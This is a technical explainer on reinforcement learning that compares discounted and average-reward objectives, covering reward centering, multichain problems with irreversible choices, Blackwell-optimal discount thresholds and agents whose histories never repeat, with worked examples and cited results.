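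vπ(s) = gπ/(1−γ) + differential value of s + an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1.

The first term is the same in every state and grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Subtracting the average reward removes this term and leaves the two that distinguish one state from another.

The simplest version keeps a running average of observed rewards. This works when the agent learns about the policy it is following, but Q-learning estimates the values of the best policy while the agent sometimes explores, so the observed rewards don't average to the best policy's average reward. In one test with seven states arranged in a row, the policy under study had an average reward of 0.25, but an agent that followed a different policy settled on an estimate of about 0.5. An error of k in this estimate shifts every value by k/(1−γ), which slows learning but doesn't change which action looks best.

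The more careful version, value-based centering, corrects the estimate with the temporal-difference error. With R̄ as the estimated average reward, each step of Q-learning becomes

δ = R − R̄ + γ · max Q(S′, a′) − Q(S, A),

followed by adding αδ to Q(S, A) and ηαδ to R̄, where α and η are small positive numbers that control the speed of learning. With a table of values, this version converges if the agent's behaviour can lead from any pair of state and action to any other. The exact limit of R̄ is hard to interpret, and the paper lists this as a shortcoming.

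Its main experiment was a queuing problem in which jobs with priorities of 1, 2, 4 or 8 compete for a limited number of servers. The agent accepts or rejects the job at the front of the queue, and accepting a job earns a reward in proportion to its priority. Each run lasted 80,000 steps, with 50 runs per setting. Near the end of training, the learned values had these magnitudes:

| Version of Q-learning | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
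|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without centering | 4.78 | 26.57 | 267.91 | 1,434.47 |
| With centering | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

The first three uncentred values fit an average reward of about 2.4 to 2.7 per step, but the last is too small. Wan, Naik and Sutton report that accepting every job in this problem already earns about 2.2 per step, which implies values of about 2,200 at γ = 0.999. After 80,000 steps, the uncentred estimates were probably still rising towards their constant.

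The agents' performance followed the same pattern. Without centering, Q-learning earned less reward at large discount factors over a wide range of settings. With centering, it did at least as well at every γ and did not get worse as γ approached 1. Adding a constant between −8 and 8 to every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies, but it greatly changed how the uncentered agents learned, while having almost no effect on the centered ones. The results were similar in three other small problems, including two with neural networks.

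Centering makes a large γ practical, but it does not make greedy choice agree with the stationary-weighted objective. Subtracting the same number from every reward lowers the values of left and right equally, so at γ = 0.8 the centered agent still takes the left loop. At γ = 1, the centered update becomes Differential Q-learning, an average-reward algorithm that Wan, Naik and Sutton proved converges in communicating problems when the values are stored in a table. Centering would also let an agent change γ during its life. When γ changes, most of the change in the values is in the constant term, which the agent can recalculate from R̄ instead of relearning. Naik, Wan and colleagues suggest starting with a low γ, when the agent knows little, and raising it later.

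The method is only for continuing problems. In a maze where the reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches the exit, subtracting the average reward of −1 makes every reward 0, so the agent's return is the same however long it takes to reach the exit.

### Results with larger networks

Later experiments support centering but weaken the claim that it makes a large γ harmless. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) tested five well-known algorithms on 21 tasks adapted from robot simulations and Atari games. Without centering, all five did poorly when γ was large or when every reward included a common offset. Value-based centering improved results on many tasks, did no harm on the others and removed the sensitivity to offsets. Long-run performance still fell as γ approached 1, but much less sharply than without centering.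 Wan and colleagues conclude that tuning γ remains worthwhile, especially in complex tasks.

Some of the failures in these experiments had little to do with discounting, since no choice of γ makes up for states that an agent never explores. In a task where a simulated humanoid had to stand up, one agent stayed for a long time in a small set of poor positions, although it was possible to leave them. Occasional random resets helped by moving the agent elsewhere.

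The best way to estimate the average reward is also unsettled. Wan and colleagues found that the running average was less effective overall than value-based centering. It still helped, even with algorithms for which it gives the wrong average in theory. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) uses the running average with SAC, a common algorithm for controlling robots, and cites a 2025 finding that it can perform as well as value-based centering with SAC.

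Value-based centering has its own weakness in deep networks. Its convergence proof relies on the fact that, in a table, each temporal-difference error produces a proportional change in the stored value, so R̄ changes in proportion to the values. A deep network adjusts many values at once, so the actual change in the estimates may not be proportional to the error given by the formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) reports that value-based centering can become unstable in deeper settings when R̄ is updated with the formula's error, averaged over a batch of experience. Using what the paper calls the implicit error, the interpretation the tabular proof relies on, reduces the instability.

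## What goes wrong when some choices cannot be undone?

The proof that γ drops out relies on three features of an ergodic problem: every policy has a stationary distribution, that distribution is unique, and it describes how a single agent divides its time in the long run. In a finite problem with irreversible choices, the first still holds, but the other two can fail.

In a finite problem, a stationary distribution always exists. For any policy and starting state, the share of the first n steps that the agent can expect to spend in each state converges as n grows, by a standard theorem that Lee and Ryu (2026) cite in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*. The limit is stationary because starting the count one step later replaces only one of the n steps, and the effect of this shrinks to zero as n grows. A stationary distribution can fail to exist only when there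 are infinitely many states, for example because the agent never meets the same situation twice.

The time shares converge even under a periodic policy, such as the warehouse's clear-out policy. Paternain, Bazerque and Ribeiro (2020), in *Policy Gradient for Continuing Tasks in Non-stationary Markov Decision Processes*, describe a similar case in which an agent visits a charging station and three other locations in a fixed order and so spends a quarter of its time at each. *When Do Off-Policy and On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Align?* (2024) defines the weights as the limit of the state probabilities as the number of steps grows. This limit always exists for aperiodic chains but not for a cycle like this one. The identity depends only on the time shares, so it holds for cycles too.

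### A choice the agent makes only once

Suppose an agent starts in state S and chooses once between two actions. The patient action gives a reward of 0 and leads to state H, where the reward is 1 on every step. The quick action gives a reward of 5 and leads to state L, where the reward is 0.8 on every step. The agent can never leave H or L.

The discounted value at S is γ/(1−γ) for the patient policy and 5 + 0.8γ/(1−γ) for the quick one:

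| Policy | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.97 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 9.0 | 19.0 | 32.3 | 99.0 |
| Quick | 12.2 | 20.2 | 30.9 | 84.2 |

The quick action is better under the start-state objective when γ is below 25/26, or about 0.96. The patient action has the higher average reward whatever the value of γ, at 1 per step compared with 0.8. Without discounting, the patient agent catches up after 26 steps, when both agents have earned 25, and is ahead from then on.

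The stationary-weighted objective can't rank the two policies at all. Under either policy, an agent in H stays in H and an agent in L stays in L, so any split of the probability between H and L is stationary. S has zero weight because the agent never returns to it. If H has probability p, the weighted average of the discounted values is

(0.8 + 0.2p) / (1−γ).

The discount factor still factors out, so the algebra of the proof still holds. But neither policy determines p. If we use the same p for both policies, they tie, and if we use a different p for each, either can score higher. So the objective isn't defined until we have a rule for choosing p.

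Most of the candidate stationary distributions also don't match the states the agent will occupy. For example, an agent that takes the quick action stays in L forever, yet the distribution that puts all its probability on H is stationary under that agent's policy.

### Tying the weights to the start

The natural repair is to use the long-run time shares from the agent's actual starting state, s₀. Lee and Ryu call these weights the recurrent visitation measure. Dewanto and Gallagher use the same weights and describe them as the stationary distribution for that start. If we write them as dπ(s | s₀), the identity becomes

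Σₛ dπ(s | s₀) · vπ(s) = gπ(s₀) / (1−γ).

The rest of the earlier proof still holds, because these weights are stationary and the expected reward under them is the average reward from s₀. Starting from S, the patient policy scores 1/(1−γ) and the quick policy scores 0.8/(1−γ). The patient policy is better at every γ, so the discount factor again does not affect the ranking.

The starting state now matters, however, because an agent that begins in L scores 0.8/(1−γ) whatever its policy would have done in S. The discounted value multiplied by 1−γ is therefore 1 from H and 0.8 from L at every γ. Naik and colleagues state that this product tends to the same limit from every starting state as γ approaches 1, which is true in an ergodic problem but not here.

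When the start is random, the ranking of policies can depend on how likely each start is. Baumann and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot that might be deployed in a small town or a big city. Suppose one policy earns 1 per step in the town and 0 in the city, a second does the reverse, and a third earns 0.8 in both. If the two places are equally likely, the third policy has the highest expected average, 0.8 against 0.5 for the others, although it isn't the best policy in either place. They conclude that the robot should learn a policy for the place it is in, which is good advice if it can find out where it is. Otherwise, the third policy is a sensible choice.

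The repair also gives no weight to S, the state where the agent made its only decision. H and L have the same values under both policies, so the decision affects the objective only by shifting weight between them. The immediate reward of 5 doesn't count. Even a reward of 5 million wouldn't count, although the patient agent would then need 25 million steps to catch up.

Paternain and colleagues criticise average reward for this reason. In their example, an agent steps left or right along a row of states numbered 0 to 10. State 10 gives a reward of 1 per step for ever, and the other states give none. Any policy with a fixed positive chance of stepping right eventually reaches state 10, so its average reward is 1. An agent that starts in state 0 and always steps right gets there in 10 steps. If it steps right only one time in ten, it needs about 4.9 billion steps on average, but its average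 reward is still 1.

The zero weight also interferes with learning. Let p now be the probability that the agent takes the patient action in S. The agent's average reward is 0.8 + 0.2p, so the gradient is 0.2 and the agent should raise p. The standard policy gradient formula for average reward weights each state by the agent's long-run share of time there. S has zero weight, and H and L involve no decision, so the formula gives a gradient of 0 and the agent learns nothing about its only choice.

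Lee and Ryu derive a formula that also works in multichain problems, as long as the policy gives every action some probability. It adds a second sum, over the transient states, which weights each state by its expected number of visits and compares actions by the average reward that follows them. For an agent that starts in S, this sum is one visit times the difference between 1 and 0.8, which gives the correct 0.2. In an ergodic problem, the second sum is zero because the same average reward follows every action.

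### One gamble and a repeated risk

An irreversible outcome can also depend on chance rather than on the agent's choice. Suppose the only action in S leads with equal probability to one of two states that the agent can never leave, one giving a reward of 1 per step and the other 0. Averaged over runs, the time shares from S are one half each, the average reward is 0.5, and the stationary-weighted objective is 0.5/(1−γ), consistent with the identity. But the long-run average in any single run is either 1 or 0, with equal probability.

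The weights therefore describe the population of agents that start in S, not any individual agent. The average-reward criterion ranks this gamble above a certain 0.45 per step because it compares expected values. Baumann and colleagues prove that when a policy's chain is aperiodic and has a single recurrent class, the average along one endless run equals the average over many runs at a distant step. Without such a chain, the two averages can differ even if nothing is irreversible, for example when gains and losses are multiplicative.

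A risk that the agent takes repeatedly has a different effect. The same delivery robot has a safe route that takes 20 steps and earns 80 points. The direct route takes 10 steps and earns 90, but it passes through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance per trip that someone destroys the robot. The direct route looks better per trip, with an expected 89 points against 80, and it takes half the time. But a robot that always uses it will almost certainly be destroyed eventually, so its average reward is 0, compared with 4 points per step on the safe route. Here, the expected average does match the average in a single life.

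This example also shows how abruptly average reward can change. The robot can average 4 only if it never takes the direct route, because any fixed probability of taking it above zero brings the average to 0. Lee and Ryu point out that such jumps occur only at policies that rule out some action completely. Their algorithm searches among policies that give every action some probability, and they guarantee that it gets close to the best of these. In the one-way choice, this restriction barely lowers the achievable average, because a policy that is nearly always patient averages nearly 1. But for the robot, all the policies in the search average 0, so the guarantee ensures only an average near 0 when 4 is possible.

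*Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2025) gives a bound that covers both the single choice and the repeated risk. Some actions lower the best average reward the agent can still expect. A policy's shortfall is at most the expected number of times it takes such actions, multiplied by the largest expected loss from any one of them, plus a term for other mistakes, such as poor decisions within the region where the agent ends up. The quick action loses 0.2 and the agent takes it once, so the shortfall is 0.2. Each direct trip has a 1% chance of losing an average of 4, an expected loss of 0.04. The robot makes 100 such trips on average before it is destroyed, so the shortfall is 4. Zurek and Chen prove that the expected number of such actions is finite in every finite problem.

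### What each assumption guarantees

Researchers usually avoid these difficulties by assuming that the problem has some structure. The strongest common assumption is that it is ergodic in the sense used here, or unichain. A weaker assumption is that the problem is communicating, which means the agent can get from any state to any other. A weakly communicating problem may also have states that are transient under every policy, such as the opening day of the warehouse.

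| Type of problem | Each policy has only one stationary distribution | Each policy has the same average reward from every start | The best achievable average is the same from every start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ergodic (unichain) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Communicating or weakly communicating | Not always | Not always | Yes |
| No restriction | Not always | Not always | Not always |

Every ergodic problem is weakly communicating, but a communicating problem need not be ergodic, as the example of the two sites showed. Suppose the sites give rewards of 1 and 0.8 per step. A policy that never moves averages 1 or 0.8, depending on where it starts. A policy that moves to the better site and stays there averages 1 from either start.

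*Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (2026) notes that a weakly communicating problem always has an optimal policy with a single recurrent class, so the best achievable average reward doesn't depend on the starting state. To compare all policies in such a problem, the weights must still depend on the starting state. But if the agent can represent every policy, some policy is best from every starting state.

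The weaker assumption, that a problem is communicating, is also easier to check, because the check requires only a graph of the possible transitions. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) cites a proof that checking whether a problem is unichain is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems.

Most of the 2026 average-reward results discussed here assume weak communication. *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* makes this assumption and notes that much earlier work needed the stronger assumption of a bounded mixing time. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* assumes weak communication for problems with constraints, and *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes it for problems where the true transition probabilities may differ from the agent's model.

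*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* starts with communicating problems and extends its results to weakly communicating ones. It also shows that a goal can make a problem irreversible even in a reversible environment. The agent's goal is to satisfy a rule about its whole history, so its state must include a record of its progress on that rule. The agent may be unable to reset this record even if it can always return to any physical location.

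The paper therefore considers only rules that no finite stretch of behaviour can violate, and designs the record so that the combined problem stays communicating. This allows rules like "keep returning to the charging station" but excludes "never enter the server room", which a single visit breaks permanently.

Even in a weakly communicating problem, an agent with limited data may be unable to tell a temporary state from a permanent one. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) illustrates this with a state outside the main region that gives its own reward and has a very small chance of leading into the region. Suppose the agent has two actions there, each with a 1/4,000 chance of leaving the state, and has observed each action 1,000 times. There is a 61% chance that the data contain no exit. If there is none, the state looks permanent, and the agent's estimate of the best average reward from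 there is the state's own reward, which may be far from the true value.

### Methods for the general case

In a weakly communicating problem, one optimality equation is enough to find a policy with the best average reward. Zurek and Chen explain that the general case needs two because the agent must both reach the best region it can and perform well inside it. The first equation keeps only the actions that don't lower the best achievable average. In the one-way choice, the patient action keeps that average at 1 and the quick action lowers it to 0.8, so the first equation rules out the quick action regardless of the reward of 5. The second equation chooses among the remaining actions using immediate rewards and differential values. A single equation with one average reward for all states would have no solution, because the best achievable average is 1 from H and 0.8 from L.

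Zurek and Chen solve these equations by planning with a known model. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also covers multichain problems, with uncertain transition probabilities. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* gives a method that learns from experience and requires only a list of the possible transitions, not their probabilities.

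The learning method first divides the states into regions where the agent could stay forever and transient states, which it can only pass through. A form of Q-learning then estimates the best average reward within each region. At the same time, the method solves a smaller problem in which the agent can either stop in a region and receive that region's average as a one-time reward, or move on and receive 0. In the one-way choice, the reward of 5 becomes 0, and the agent chooses between stopping rewards of 1 and 0.8. The method provably eventually finds a policy with the best average reward from every starting state.

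An agent with only one run still can't learn where both actions in S lead, so the method can use data from a simulator or several separate runs.

The basic version of the method can also perform badly before the agent settles. In the paper's example, an agent moves among three states, where it can average a reward of at most 2/3 per step, and one of them has an exit to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. From one of the other states, the direct step to the exit incurs a penalty of K, while a detour collects a reward of 2 on the way. Both routes have an average reward of 1, so the criterion doesn't distinguish between them, and a method that chooses the quickest way out incurs the penalty, however large K is. The paper develops two further algorithms that did better in this respect in its experiments. One of them tries to take the early rewards into account by using discounted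 problems to approximate the differential values.

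## Is a discount factor close enough to one a sufficient remedy?

In a finite problem, raising the discount factor far enough always works. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite Markov decision process has a policy that is optimal for every γ above some threshold below 1. This policy also has the highest average reward from every starting state. The theorem holds whatever the recurrent classes are, so it covers multichain problems too. But the threshold differs from problem to problem, can be extremely close to 1, and depends on facts that a learning agent usually doesn't have.

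### Why a threshold exists

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* gives the proof step by step. It starts from the linear equations for a policy's discounted values. Because γ appears in their coefficients, each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. In the two-state warehouse, for example, a full warehouse is worth 3/(1−γ²) under the clear-out policy and 1.6/(1−γ) under the steady one. The difference between two such ratios is also a ratio of polynomials, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many values of γ. The difference between the two warehouse values is zero only at γ = 0.875.

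An optimal policy under discounting needs only one fixed action per state, and a finite problem has finitely many such policies. There are therefore finitely many crossing points, so one is the largest. Above it, no two policies switch rank in any state, so a policy that is optimal there stays optimal as the discount factor rises toward 1, which makes it Blackwell-optimal. This argument requires a finite problem and can fail when an agent never returns to any state.

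Below the largest crossing, the best policy can change repeatedly as γ rises. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* constructs problems with only two policies in which the better one alternates any number of times, at any chosen values of γ. A designer who raises γ from 0.9 to 0.99 and gets the same policy therefore can't conclude that it would still be the best at 0.999.

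A Blackwell-optimal policy can be optimal from one discount factor upwards, yet still tie at a higher one with a policy that is not Blackwell-optimal. Suppose an agent chooses once between three streams of reward, each followed by zeros: 1 immediately; 0, then 6, then −8; or 0, then 8/3, then −16/9. Taking the 1 is optimal for every γ from 1/2 upwards. But at exactly γ = 3/4 the last stream is also worth 1, so a program that solves the problem at 3/4 may return it, although it is worse at every higher γ. The threshold that matters in practice is therefore 3/4, the lowest value above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. This threshold is called the Blackwell discount factor.

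### Why average reward comes first

The decomposition behind reward centering explains why a Blackwell-optimal policy also maximises average reward. In the two-state chain from the proof, an agent that starts in A expects rewards of 1, 0.9, 0.84 and so on, approaching the average of 0.75. Each expected reward is 0.75 plus a deviation, which starts at 0.25 and is multiplied by 0.6 at each step. The discounted sum of the constant part is 0.75/(1−γ), and that of the deviations is 0.25/(1−0.6γ), which approaches 0.625 as γ approaches 1.

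In general, for any policy in a finite problem,

vπ(s) = gπ(s)/(1−γ) + hπ(s) + a remainder that vanishes as γ approaches 1.

The middle term, hπ(s), is the differential value, also called the bias. For the chain started in A, the three terms are:

| γ | Average reward/(1−γ) | Bias | Remainder | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 0.625 | −0.082 | 8.043 |
| 0.99 | 75 | 0.625 | −0.009 | 75.616 |
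| 0.999 | 750 | 0.625 | −0.001 | 750.624 |

Periodic policies need slightly more care because their deviations never die out. Under the clear-out policy, the deviations starting from a full warehouse are +1.5, −1.5, +1.5 and so on. Their discounted sum is 1.5/(1+γ), which tends to 0.75 as γ approaches one, and this limit is the bias.

The values of two policies from the same state differ by the gap in average reward divided by 1−γ, plus the gap in bias, plus a term that vanishes as γ approaches 1. If the averages differ, the first term grows without limit and eventually outweighs any gap in bias. A policy that stays optimal as γ approaches 1 must therefore have the highest average reward from every state, even when the best average differs between states. In the one-way choice, the patient policy's average reward is 0.2 higher but its bias is 5.2 lower, so it has the higher value once the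 effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), exceeds 5.2/0.2, or 26 steps.

### Losses that average reward ignores

The bias can distinguish two policies that have the same average reward. Paternain and colleagues' walker has an average reward of 1 whether it reaches state 10 in 10 steps or in about 4.9 billion. But its bias from state 0 is −10 in the first case and about −4.9 billion in the second, because each step on the way earns 1 less than the average.

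*Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Schneckenreither, 2020) gives an example in which two loops differ only in the timing of their rewards. From a middle state, an agent can take the left loop, which yields rewards of 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, or the right loop, which yields 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on. Both average 1 per step. The bias at the middle state is 0.5 for the left loop and −0.5 for the right, so an agent that breaks ties by bias chooses left.

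Arthur Veinott extended this idea in 1969 to a whole family of criteria. A policy π is n-discount optimal, for n = −1, 0, 1 and so on, if

limit, as γ approaches 1, of ( vπ(s) − vπ′(s) ) / (1−γ)ⁿ

is at least 0 for every state s and every other policy π′. With n = −1, the difference is multiplied by 1−γ, which leaves only the gap in average reward. With n = 0, policies that tie on average reward are compared by bias. Higher values of n bring in successive terms of the remainder, and a Blackwell-optimal policy satisfies the criterion for every n. In a problem with N states, it is enough to check up to n = N−2, a result of Veinott's that Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, improve for problems without randomness.

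The criteria with higher n soon stop mattering much. Suppose an agent can either borrow 1 today and repay 1 tomorrow, or do nothing. Borrowing changes neither the average reward nor the bias, but it adds 1−γ to the discounted value. Borrowing is therefore better under the criterion with n = 1, though few designers would mind which option their agent chose.

A more serious limitation is that all these criteria only break ties between policies with the same average reward. A policy that averages 0.001 more per step than another is preferred even if it first has to give up a million units of reward. Bias-optimality prevents pointless losses, but it doesn't limit how much reward an agent will give up for a slightly higher long-run average.

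### The delivery robot

The delivery robot of Baumann and colleagues shows how close to 1 the discount factor may have to be. Its direct route earns 90 points in 10 steps, with a 1% risk of destruction per trip, and its safe route earns 80 in 20. Baumann and colleagues leave the role of discounting in such problems open, but we can calculate it if the robot collects its points at the end of each trip and gets nothing for a fatal one. The values at the start of a trip then satisfy

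V(direct) = 0.99 · ( 90γ⁹ + γ¹⁰ · V(direct) ) and V(safe) = 80γ¹⁹ + γ²⁰ · V(safe).

| Route | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always direct | 778 | 4,447 | 8,100 |
| Always safe | 363 | 3,962 | 39,962 |

The safe route has the higher discounted return only when γ is above about 0.9992, which corresponds to an effective horizon of about 1,240 steps. At γ = 0.999, a robot that maximizes discounted return with perfect knowledge of the problem still takes the direct route on every trip. Fewer than 1 in 150 such robots would survive 500 trips.

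The threshold depends on how dangerous the route is. While the robot lasts, it earns about 9 points per step on the direct route and 4 on the safe one. If the chance of destruction per trip is p, the chance per step is about p/10, and this has the same effect on the direct route's value as extra discounting. The two values are roughly 9/(1−γ + p/10) and 4/(1−γ), which are equal when 1−γ = 0.08p. The exact equations give:

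| Chance of destruction per trip | Expected life on the direct route | γ above which the safe route wins | Effective horizon at that γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 steps | 0.9915 | 117 steps |
| 1% | 1,000 steps | 0.9992 | 1,242 steps |
| 0.1% | 10,000 steps | 0.99992 | 12,500 steps |
| 0.01% | 100,000 steps | 0.999992 | 125,000 steps |

The threshold rises as the hazard falls, because the loss moves further into the future. For any fixed γ, a discounted agent will therefore choose the route that eventually destroys it if the hazard is small enough. For example, an agent with a γ of 0.99999 chooses that route when the hazard is 0.01%. If the hazard is exactly zero, however, the direct route is better at every γ. No single discount factor works for every environment, even among problems as simple as this one.

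The agent also can't easily find out which row of the table it is in. If the hazard is 0.01%, a robot that has made 1,000 direct trips has a 90% chance of never having had an accident. Without an accident, its experience matches that of a robot on a perfectly safe road, where the direct route is the right choice. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* lists two main obstacles to using discounted algorithms in place of average-reward ones: how close γ must be to 1 depends on unknown dynamics, and learning becomes unstable as γ approaches 1.

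The discounted agent may sometimes be right to take the direct route. At a hazard of one in a billion, a robot taking that route would last 10 billion steps on average and earn more than twice as much per step as on the safe route. An owner who plans to replace the robot after ten years should want it to take the direct route. But average reward and Blackwell optimality require the safe route, however small the hazard.

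### How close is close enough?

A designer who knows the size of the problem and how finely its probabilities are specified can calculate a γ that is certainly high enough. Suppose there are N states, rewards are integers of magnitude at most r, and every transition probability is a multiple of 1/D. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* gives a bound of this kind without any assumption about recurrent classes. The method treats each discount factor at which the values of two policies cross as a root of a polynomial that also has a root at 1. A result from number theory gives a minimum distance between different roots of such a polynomial, which depends on its degree and the size of its coefficients.

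The latest bound comes from Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*. They compare only policies that differ in a single state, which gives polynomials of about half the degree and with much smaller coefficients. They prove that an effective horizon longer than

1 + 4 · r · D^(N−1) · C

is always enough, where C is the number of ways to choose half of N+1 objects, rounding down. They also correct an earlier argument by Gaubert and colleagues, which relied on a published theorem that had left out a necessary condition.

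The improvement in three years is enormous, but the numbers are still far too large to use. For a problem with 10 states, probabilities in whole percentages and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, the formulas give these horizons:

| Result | Effective horizon |
|---|---|
| *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, always enough | about 10⁹⁵² steps |
| Gaubert and colleagues, always enough | about 10⁴⁸ steps |
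| Allamigeon and colleagues, always enough | about 2 × 10²¹ steps |
| Allamigeon and colleagues, needed in their hardest example | about 10¹⁸ steps |

The last row means that a better proof can't reduce the general bound much further. Its example can be restated with rewards to be maximised. An agent at the bottom of a ladder with nine rungs can rest for a reward of 0 or start climbing for a reward of −1. At each rung it has a 1% chance of moving up and otherwise falls back to the bottom. The top gives a reward of 1 per step forever. An agent that always climbs will eventually reach the top, so climbing has an average reward of 1 and is Blackwell-optimal. But the agent has to start climbing about 10¹⁸ times on average before it succeeds, and a discounted agent with a shorter horizon than that will rest.

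Both randomness and the permanence of the top contribute to this number. Gaubert and colleagues cite an earlier result that, in problems without randomness, a horizon of 8rN³ steps is enough for the best average reward, which is 8,000 steps in the 10-state case. Blackwell optimality is more demanding even in problems without randomness. Allamigeon and colleagues construct such problems in which the threshold approaches 1 faster than any inverse power of N approaches 0.

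All these bounds require D, and Allamigeon and colleagues note that no bound is possible without some such restriction on the data. The robot example shows why, since its threshold approaches 1 as the hazard shrinks, while the number of states and the rewards stay the same.

### The cost of a long horizon

A very long horizon is less of an obstacle for a planner that knows the whole model. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* points out that linear programming can solve a discounted problem in time that depends on the number of digits in γ, not on 1/(1−γ). The number of digits γ needs to meet the paper's bound grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

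Learning from experience is much more demanding. Gaubert and colleagues cite methods whose data requirements grow with the cube of the horizon, 1/(1−γ). Raising γ from 0.99 to the robot's threshold makes the horizon about 12 times longer, so these methods need about 1,900 times as much data.

The difference between a good action and a bad one can also become too small to detect. In Schneckenreither's two loops, going right once and then always left only delays a reward of 2 by one step, which lowers the discounted value by 2(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, going left is worth 100.502 and going right is worth 100.482. Reward centering removes the 100 that they share but leaves the difference at 0.02, and a higher γ would make it smaller. With function approximation, an error of that size can easily reverse the choice.

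Schneckenreither deals with this by subtracting the average reward and keeping two sets of estimates, one with γ at or near 1 and one with a lower γ. The agent first finds the actions whose high-γ estimates are within a small tolerance of the best. It then chooses among them with the low-γ estimates, which at γ = 0.8 are about 0.56 for left and 0.15 for right. The algorithm found the optimal policy in all three of his test problems. But the method assumes that every policy has a single recurrent class, and the user must still choose a tolerance that suits the problem.

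### Settling for nearly the best average

A designer who will accept an average reward slightly below the best possible can use a much lower γ. Recent algorithms that solve average-reward problems through discounted ones rely on this. How low γ can be depends on H, the span of the optimal policy's bias (the difference between its largest and smallest values). H measures how much total reward an agent can lose by starting in a bad state rather than a good one, if it follows the optimal policy from then on.

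*A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (Hong and Tewari, 2025) starts from a known result for problems where the best achievable average reward is the same from every state. The optimal discounted value of each state, multiplied by 1−γ, is then within (1−γ)H of that best average. The identity that removes γ from the stationary-weighted objective shows that a policy's average reward equals its discounted values, multiplied by 1−γ and averaged over the states it visits in the long run. If the policy is optimal for γ, each of these scaled values is at most (1−γ)H below the best average, so the policy's average reward is too.

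In the warehouse, H is 1.6. At γ = 0.8, the guarantee is an average of at least 1.6 − 0.2 × 1.6, or 1.28, and the clear-out policy that discounting selects earns 1.5. Setting γ to 1 − ε/H is enough to come within ε of the best average. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward MDPs* (2023) uses this rule and shows that about H/ε² samples for each state-action pair can be enough, ignoring constants and logarithms. An older analysis needed 1/ε times as many because it used a bound for discounted learning that grows with the cube of 1/(1 − γ).

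Hong and Tewari apply the same approach to problems with very many states, where the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known set of features. Their algorithm's total shortfall over T steps grows only as the square root of T, and its computing time doesn't depend on the number of states. The algorithm requires H, or an upper limit on it, as an input, and a loose limit weakens the guarantee. They must also assume there are no traps, because an agent that falls into one loses a fixed amount on every remaining step.

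Other conditions apply when learning from a fixed dataset. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) compares the learned policy with a target policy that has a single recurrent class. The effective horizon must be at least m, where m measures the amount of data on the states that the target policy keeps visiting. The shortfall then shrinks roughly as 1/√m. The data must also include a minimum number of observations of the target policy's action in every state, even states where the policy spends no time in the long run. This minimum grows with the square of the target policy's hitting time, which measures how long the policy can take to reach a state that it keeps revisiting.

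When traps are possible, H is no longer enough to set the discount factor. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (2024) shows that the horizon must also take account of B, a limit on how long a policy can spend in transient states before it settles into a recurrent class. The robot's optimal policy has a bias span of less than 100 points, so with H alone, a designer who would accept a shortfall of 1 point per step might set the horizon at 100 steps (γ = 0.99). The agent would then take the direct route and end up with an average of 0 instead of 4. On that route, the robot lasts 1,000 steps on average before it reaches its permanent state, so B is at least 1,000, which is much closer to the horizon of 1,242 that the agent needs. To choose γ using B, the designer must already know roughly how long a robot lasts on the direct route.

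## What happens when the agent never meets the same history twice?

Every result so far assumes a finite set of states that fully describe the agent's situation. In many problems, what happens next can depend on anything that has happened before, and the agent can't tell which parts of its past matter. In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Hutter (2006) argues that theory has to cover such cases because the real world is neither fully observable nor ergodic. He gives losing an arm as an example of an irreversible event.

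An agent can manage without states by treating its whole history, the full sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far, as its situation. In *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), for example, a policy gives the probability of each action after each history, and the environment gives the probability of each observation and reward that could follow. A history gets longer at every step, so none occurs twice in one life.

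If the agent never meets the same history twice, there is no stationary distribution over histories. The history grows by one at each time step, so it has length n only if it had length n−1 at the previous step. Under a stationary distribution, lengths n and n−1 would therefore have the same probability. No history has length 0 after a step, so length 0 would have probability 0, and so would every other length. But the probabilities have to add up to 1. The weights dπ that removed γ from the objective in an ergodic problem therefore don't exist here.

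### Counting every moment of one life equally

We can still average over time. Take a single life with rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, each between 0 and 1. The discounted return from step k is the discounted sum of the rewards the agent actually receives from then on:

Gₖ = rₖ + γrₖ₊₁ + γ²rₖ₊₂ + …

Let Uₘ be the average of the first m rewards. To compare Uₘ with (1−γ) times the average of the first m returns, we count how often each reward appears in those returns.

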